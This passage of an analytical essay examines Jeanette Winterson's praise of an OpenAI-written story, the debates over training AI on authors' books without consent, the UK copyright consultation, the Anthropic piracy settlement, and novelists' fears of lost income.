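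Readers do sometimes care afterwards whether a writer lived through what the text describes. If a memoir of bereavement turns out to be invented, many feel cheated, even though the sentences haven't changed, because they had taken it as the testimony of someone who had been bereaved. The OpenAI story didn't mislead anyone in this way, since Altman announced that a model had written it and the narrator keeps disowning the feelings it describes.

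Michel could accept all this and still value the story less, because there is nobody in it to get to know. He thinks most people share that preference, and points out that they still watch human chess players even though computers play better. He may well be right about what readers will buy, but that wouldn't mean Winterson was wrong to be moved by the story.

Winterson has more trouble defending the word "literature", which she defined in her article as "a way of seeing". Moving a reader to tears doesn't show that anyone saw anything. If AI has no feelings and, as she agreed in Sydney, intelligence needs a body, it is hard to explain how a model could have a way of seeing. She would have to argue either that seeing doesn't require feeling or that an arrangement of other people's words can amount to a new way of seeing. The second argument seems more promising and would suit a writer who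 has spent much of her career rearranging old stories, but she didn't make it in Sydney.

### *One Aladdin Two Lamps* and after

Winterson's next book, *One Aladdin Two Lamps*, came out in Britain on 13 November 2025. It mixes memoir and polemic with retellings of *One Thousand and One Nights*, in which Shahrazad puts off her execution by telling the king stories. Winterson again writes about Turing and Lovelace, likening them to the adventurers in the tales. Csenge Gy, in *Jeanette Winterson's One Aladdin Two Lamps*, called the book "a love letter to fiction". But Emily Lawford (2025), in *Jeanette Winterson's thousand and one yawns*, complained that Winterson kept stopping good stories to explain that they were about AI, crypto or the climate.

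The book repeats Winterson's hopes for machines. In Sydney she had said that AI can't be bribed with yachts. Kirkus Reviews' *One Aladdin Two Lamps* reports her speculation that sentient AI, having no interest in possessions, might offer an escape from mind-numbing work and consumerism. Near the end she asks what should survive if consciousness no longer needs biology. Norah Piehl, in *Editorial Content for One Aladdin Two Lamps*, quotes her answer: the spirit that "allows both love and language to come forward". Her answer is hard to reconcile with her reason for saying that AI can't feel. If emotion needs a limbic system, more capable programs won't feel anything either. She would have to believe that feeling can arise in some other way, as her remark about "sublime emotions" suggested.

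She had held this expectation since at least 2023, when she called AI "likely to become sentient in some way" in The Irish Times' *I am not afraid of technology*. Her concession in Sydney was about existing programs and doesn't seem to have changed her forecast. But in Sydney she did narrow her claim about the OpenAI story, from a finished success to a promising draft.

At events for the book, Winterson talked mostly about human storytelling. The student writer maariyadaud, in *Celebrating the grand citadel of the mind*, reported that at the Manchester Literature Festival Winterson imagined Silicon Valley men uploading themselves to computers and ending up as genies in lamps, much like a joke she had made to Walsh. Bella Henry (2025), in *One Aladdin Two Lamps*, thought the message of the launch was about what reliance on algorithms does to creative thinking, but she quotes little of what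 Winterson said about AI.

Winterson came closer to her critics' position when discussing her own craft. She told Lennie Roeber-Tsiongas, in the interview *Jeanette Winterson Thinks Writer's Block Is a Con Job*, that all writing is about discomfort and is "a lie detector that starts with yourself". By this standard, a language model that feels nothing isn't writing, because it has no discomfort to work through. But she was advising writers and didn't mention AI, so it would be unfair to treat the remark as a retraction.

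The book also has passages on Altman, according to the Daily Herald's *A groundbreaking writer finds a novel way to air her grievances*, but none of these reviewers reports that she discusses his story in it. Malvern Festival of Ideas' *The Stories We Tell* (2026) advertised a talk she was due to give on 14 March 2026 about storytelling as "a revolutionary act", as part of a programme on social change. She also speaks at technology conferences and writes a newsletter, Mind Over Matter, according to Simon & Schuster's *Jeanette Winterson*, so she may have said more about AI fiction at the conferences or in the newsletter.

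## Training without consent and the threat to authors' incomes

Some critics objected less to the OpenAI story than to the business behind it. They complained that AI companies had copied authors' books without permission or payment, and that the resulting programs would compete with those authors for readers. Neither complaint depends on the story being bad. Authors have more reason to fear competition if AI writes well, which is why Kamila Shamsie could enjoy the story and still worry about her future.

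### Books as raw material

Nick Harkaway wanted people to see the program as a product instead of a mind. "These are software companies consuming creative works to derive a marketable software tool," he said, according to The Express Tribune. He asked whether the British government would protect "the rights of individual creative workers" or help create more tech billionaires.

Dave Eggers said that AI cuts and pastes "text stolen from the internet." He was mostly wrong about the cutting and pasting, because a language model generates its sentences token by token. But he could still be right that OpenAI took the text it needed without asking. A company has to collect copies of texts before it can train a model on them, and the argument over theft is mainly about those copies.

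Dan Conway of the Publishers Association, a British trade body, called the story "further proof" that OpenAI was training its models on copyrighted literature, according to Nerd News' *Has a new AI cracked creative writing?* The story's phrase "a democracy of ghosts" seems to support him, since it comes from Nabokov's *Pnin*, which is still in copyright. But the model could have picked it up from critics and bloggers who quote it. In any case, Nerd News notes that OpenAI has admitted it can't train such models without copyrighted work, so the dispute is over whether it needs permission.

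Ingram, who liked the story, regards training as fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent. He admits that most of his colleagues call it theft. He compares training to the way Google indexes books and websites. A weakness of this comparison is that a search index helps people find a book, while a program that writes fiction may give them something to read instead.

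Less than two days after Altman posted the story, OpenAI wrote to the US government arguing for AI's "freedom to learn" from copyrighted material. The timing may be a coincidence, but Santiago Cortes, who doesn't mention Winterson, connected the two events and accused Altman of destroying writers' livelihoods.

### Winterson's appeal and the opt-out

In February 2025, a month before she praised the story, Winterson had sided with authors on this subject. She told The Bookseller that writers' work is "not just data" and is "certainly not there for big tech to read because they can", and she asked the government to reconsider its plans "so that we become more than fodder for big tech". She pointed out that Britain had passed the first copyright law in 1710 and that Dickens had later fought for copyright against the pirates of his day. She added that most writers don't make a fortune and that,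 like polar bears, they want somebody to look after the ice around them, not to put them in a zoo.

The plan she opposed was the government's preferred option of the four in a consultation that ran from December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It would have created a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, so that AI developers could copy a work for training unless its rights holder had opted out. At present a company generally has to ask first, and an author who doesn't reply has not agreed. Under the plan, an author who did nothing would have lost the right to refuse, even if she had never heard of the rule or didn't know who was copying her books. The novelist Kate Mosse said an opt-out "won't work", and the novelist Richard Osman called the use of copyrighted work without permission or payment "theft".

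In her article, Winterson did address how OpenAI got its material. Nerd News quotes her as saying that the fuss about "robbing creatives of their copyright" was right. She argued that technology companies find money for lawyers and lobbyists and should find it for artists too, and added, "It really is that simple." She agreed with Harkaway and Eggers that the companies owed writers money, but she was clearer about payment than about writers' right to refuse the use of their work.

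### Where the law stands

Winterson's side defeated the opt-out, but nothing has replaced it. In January 2025 the House of Lords voted by 145 to 126 to amend a data bill with provisions that would make existing copyright law easier to enforce. The two Houses then passed the bill back and forth. They settled on a compromise that required the government to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026).

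Ministers wrote in the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a broad copyright exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". Only 3% of consultation respondents had backed it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). Most of the 11,520 responses came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many followed template letters, so the figure doesn't measure public opinion. Some AI developers and researchers also disliked the plan, because they thought it was stricter than the rules in other countries.

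Ministers said they would not change copyright law until they were confident that a reform would work. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a law making AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they train on. Ministers replied in August, promising only to look at best practice. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture and media, complained in a letter to the creative industries minister that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take. She also asked which minister was responsible, since this was unclear after a reorganization of departments (House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026)).

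British law may have little effect on companies like OpenAI. The UK government acknowledges that developers often train their models in the countries with the most flexible rules, and developers argue that training without a licence is lawful in some countries, including the United States.

The biggest payment to authors so far has come from an American case against OpenAI's rival Anthropic. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported that another judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, by which time authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the books.

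The settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, listed the first payments, of about 70% of each award, as expected in the week of 23 November. The rest will follow after Anthropic pays its last instalment into the fund. The Authors Guild's *Important Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) gave American writers the same information. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026), published on the technology site Paktechstan, has since reported that the money began to arrive that week, at $2,203.56 a book. It also reported that traditionally published authors split the sum equally with their publishers by default. That would leave such an author with roughly $1,500 a book in total.

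The settlement compensates authors for piracy, not for training. On Alsup's reasoning, a company that bought one copy of every book could train on all of them and owe authors only the usual royalties on those sales. Winterson's "It really is that simple" was too hopeful, because a judge can agree that a company stole books and still allow it to train on them without paying for that use. Other American cases are continuing, and another court may disagree with Alsup.

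### Praising the output and condemning the training

A reader can admire a story and still object to how a company made it possible, because whether OpenAI paid for its training data doesn't affect whether a sentence about grief is good. Winterson could even argue that the story's quality strengthens the writers' claim, since the better the product, the more their work must have been worth.

Other writers also object to training without consent but are open to using AI. The novelist Kate Pullinger writes in *I Would Prefer Not to Be Publicly Shamed* (2026) that Anthropic used fifteen of her titles without permission, and that the settlement covers six of them. She is nevertheless considering whether to write with AI, perhaps using a small model trained only on her own published work. In Kill Your Darlings' *Writing in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the Australian writer Yassmin Abdel-Magied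 says that most available models are "built from stolen data". She therefore avoids the big companies' products, but she does not object to the technology itself and has tried open-source models for proofreading and notes on structure.

Abdel-Magied makes a sacrifice for her position by giving up the products she disapproves of. Winterson told Toby Walsh in Sydney that she would "totally" like to work with a large language model, but didn't say whether its makers would need to have paid for their books. If she used an ordinary commercial model, she would be supporting the companies she had accused of robbery. That would weaken her protest, but it wouldn't make her wrong about the story.

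Her comparison between people and machines creates a more serious problem. In February she had insisted that writers' work is "not just data", but in Sydney she said of everything that forms a person, "it's all data", according to UNSW Sydney's transcript. A person who learns to write by reading Winterson owes her the price of the book, or nothing if a friend lends it. If a model learns in much the same way, as OpenAI's "freedom to learn" argument assumes, it is hard to see why OpenAI should owe her more.

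She could reply that the resemblance between human learning and AI training ends once money is involved. A student who has read her novels can't be in a million places at once, and no company owns what the student has learned. A company can copy whole libraries and sell subscriptions to the resulting program. This seems a good enough reason to treat the two cases differently, and she hinted at ownership in her article when she wrote that "AI is trained on our data", a line eWeek quoted. But she didn't develop the point in Sydney, where she used the comparison only to make people and machines seem more alike.

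### Lending a good name

In May 2026 the Polish novelist Olga Tokarczuk, who won the 2018 Nobel Prize in Literature, told a business and technology congress in Poznań that AI "expands horizons" and could be an enormous asset to writers. She said she had asked a chatbot what songs her characters might listen to. After an outcry, she said she used AI to speed up preliminary research and had not written her forthcoming book with it.

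Charman (2026) noted in *Why Olga Tokarczuk Is Wrong About AI* that many people were disappointed to hear "such an endorsement" from a respected and uncommercial author. Mastercard sponsored the congress, and its speakers included representatives of Uber and McDonald's. Charman thought that attempts to rehabilitate AI in this setting began to look like "art-washing", in which a business uses the prestige of art to improve its image.

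Charman was criticising Tokarczuk, and none of the people who answered Winterson is known to have accused her of the same thing. Winterson also has a better defence, because she wrote in a newspaper instead of speaking at a sponsored congress, and she demanded payment for artists in the same article. But Ingram and The Express Tribune both reported that she admired the story without mentioning that she wanted OpenAI to pay. Winterson can't control what other people quote, but "beautiful and moving" was an excellent phrase for promoting OpenAI's unreleased writing program.

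### Who loses work

Paying authors for training wouldn't protect them from competition, since a company could pay for every book it used and still sell a program that replaced the people who wrote them. Shamsie asked what would become of "my vocation, my livelihood" if AI was already this good in its infancy. Tracy Chevalier said that if AI learned to add the human "magic" she found missing, "then I fear for my job".

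Chevalier later argued, more gloomily, that AI doesn't need the magic. She said publishers would save on advances and royalties, and readers would buy cheaper machine-made novels as they buy machine-made jumpers, although hand-knitted ones are better. She was responding to a survey of British novelists, described in the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. Between February and May 2025, the researcher Clementine Collett surveyed 258 published novelists, 32 literary agents and 42 people who work in fiction publishing, all of whom took part anonymously. She also held interviews, focus groups and a forum.

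Just over half of the novelists (51%) thought AI was likely to end up replacing their work entirely, and 85% expected it to reduce their future income, but novelists have no special ability to forecast the market. Another figure, 39%, is the share who said AI had already reduced their income. This is closer to evidence of harm, but it is self-reported and doesn't show how much they lost. Novelists who were worried about AI may also have been more likely to answer a survey about it.

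A third of the novelists surveyed used AI in their work, mostly for tasks such as looking things up, and 80% of all respondents agreed that it benefits parts of society. But 93% of the novelists said they would probably or definitely opt out of having their work used to train AI if the government gave them that option, which suggests that Winterson's February appeal was close to the mainstream view in her profession.

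Winterson discussed jobs in Sydney, when Walsh asked her about working with a language model. She said that the invention of the camera "at the beginning of the 20th century" had dismayed mediocre portrait painters but delighted Picasso, who saw that it would free painting from "the burden of representation". It was a win for everybody, she said, "except if you were really rubbish at painting". She then predicted "a lot of hollowing out of middle ground", with work for plumbers, gardeners and people at the top, but perhaps not for many in between. She thought this would be a problem only if society didn't "share the goodies", for instance through a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

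Her date is wrong by about sixty years. Louis Daguerre's photographic process became public in 1839, and photographers had been selling portraits for around four decades when Picasso was born in 1881. The error also damages her argument, because painters of miniature portraits began losing customers in the 1840s and most of them were dead before Cubism. Photography may well have been good for painting in the long run, but it did not benefit the painters who lost work to it.

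The comparison also leaves out the complaint about training data. Language models need other people's writing to work, and the UK government observes that their output "may compete with the very creators they learn from". A camera records light from the sitter and doesn't need other people's portraits, so portrait painters could resent photographers but couldn't say that their paintings had been used to make the camera.

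Earlier in the same conversation, Winterson had offered a better comparison, one her critics could accept in full. She described a factory owner whose machine does the work of eight men, so he dismisses seven and pays the eighth half his wages. She said the benefits of progress took a very long time to reach ordinary people, and she hoped society would not repeat the mistake with AI.

Most novelists earn their living in this middle ground. The median income of a British author was £7,000 in 2022, according to the University of Cambridge. Collett says that many rely on freelance copywriting and translation, which are "rapidly drying up" because of AI. Respondents thought that writers of romance, thrillers and crime were in the most danger. Few of these people are the equivalent of Picasso, but they aren't necessarily "rubbish". Some good novelists spend years doing such work before a book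 succeeds. Winterson had defended them in February, saying that most writers don't get rich and "deserve to be protected".

Winterson conceded much of what Shamsie and Chevalier feared when she predicted a hollowed-out middle. Her optimism depended on governments sharing out the gains, but she gave Walsh little reason to expect that they would. She complained that politicians had failed for years to regulate big technology companies, and called that year's list of the richest people "obscene".
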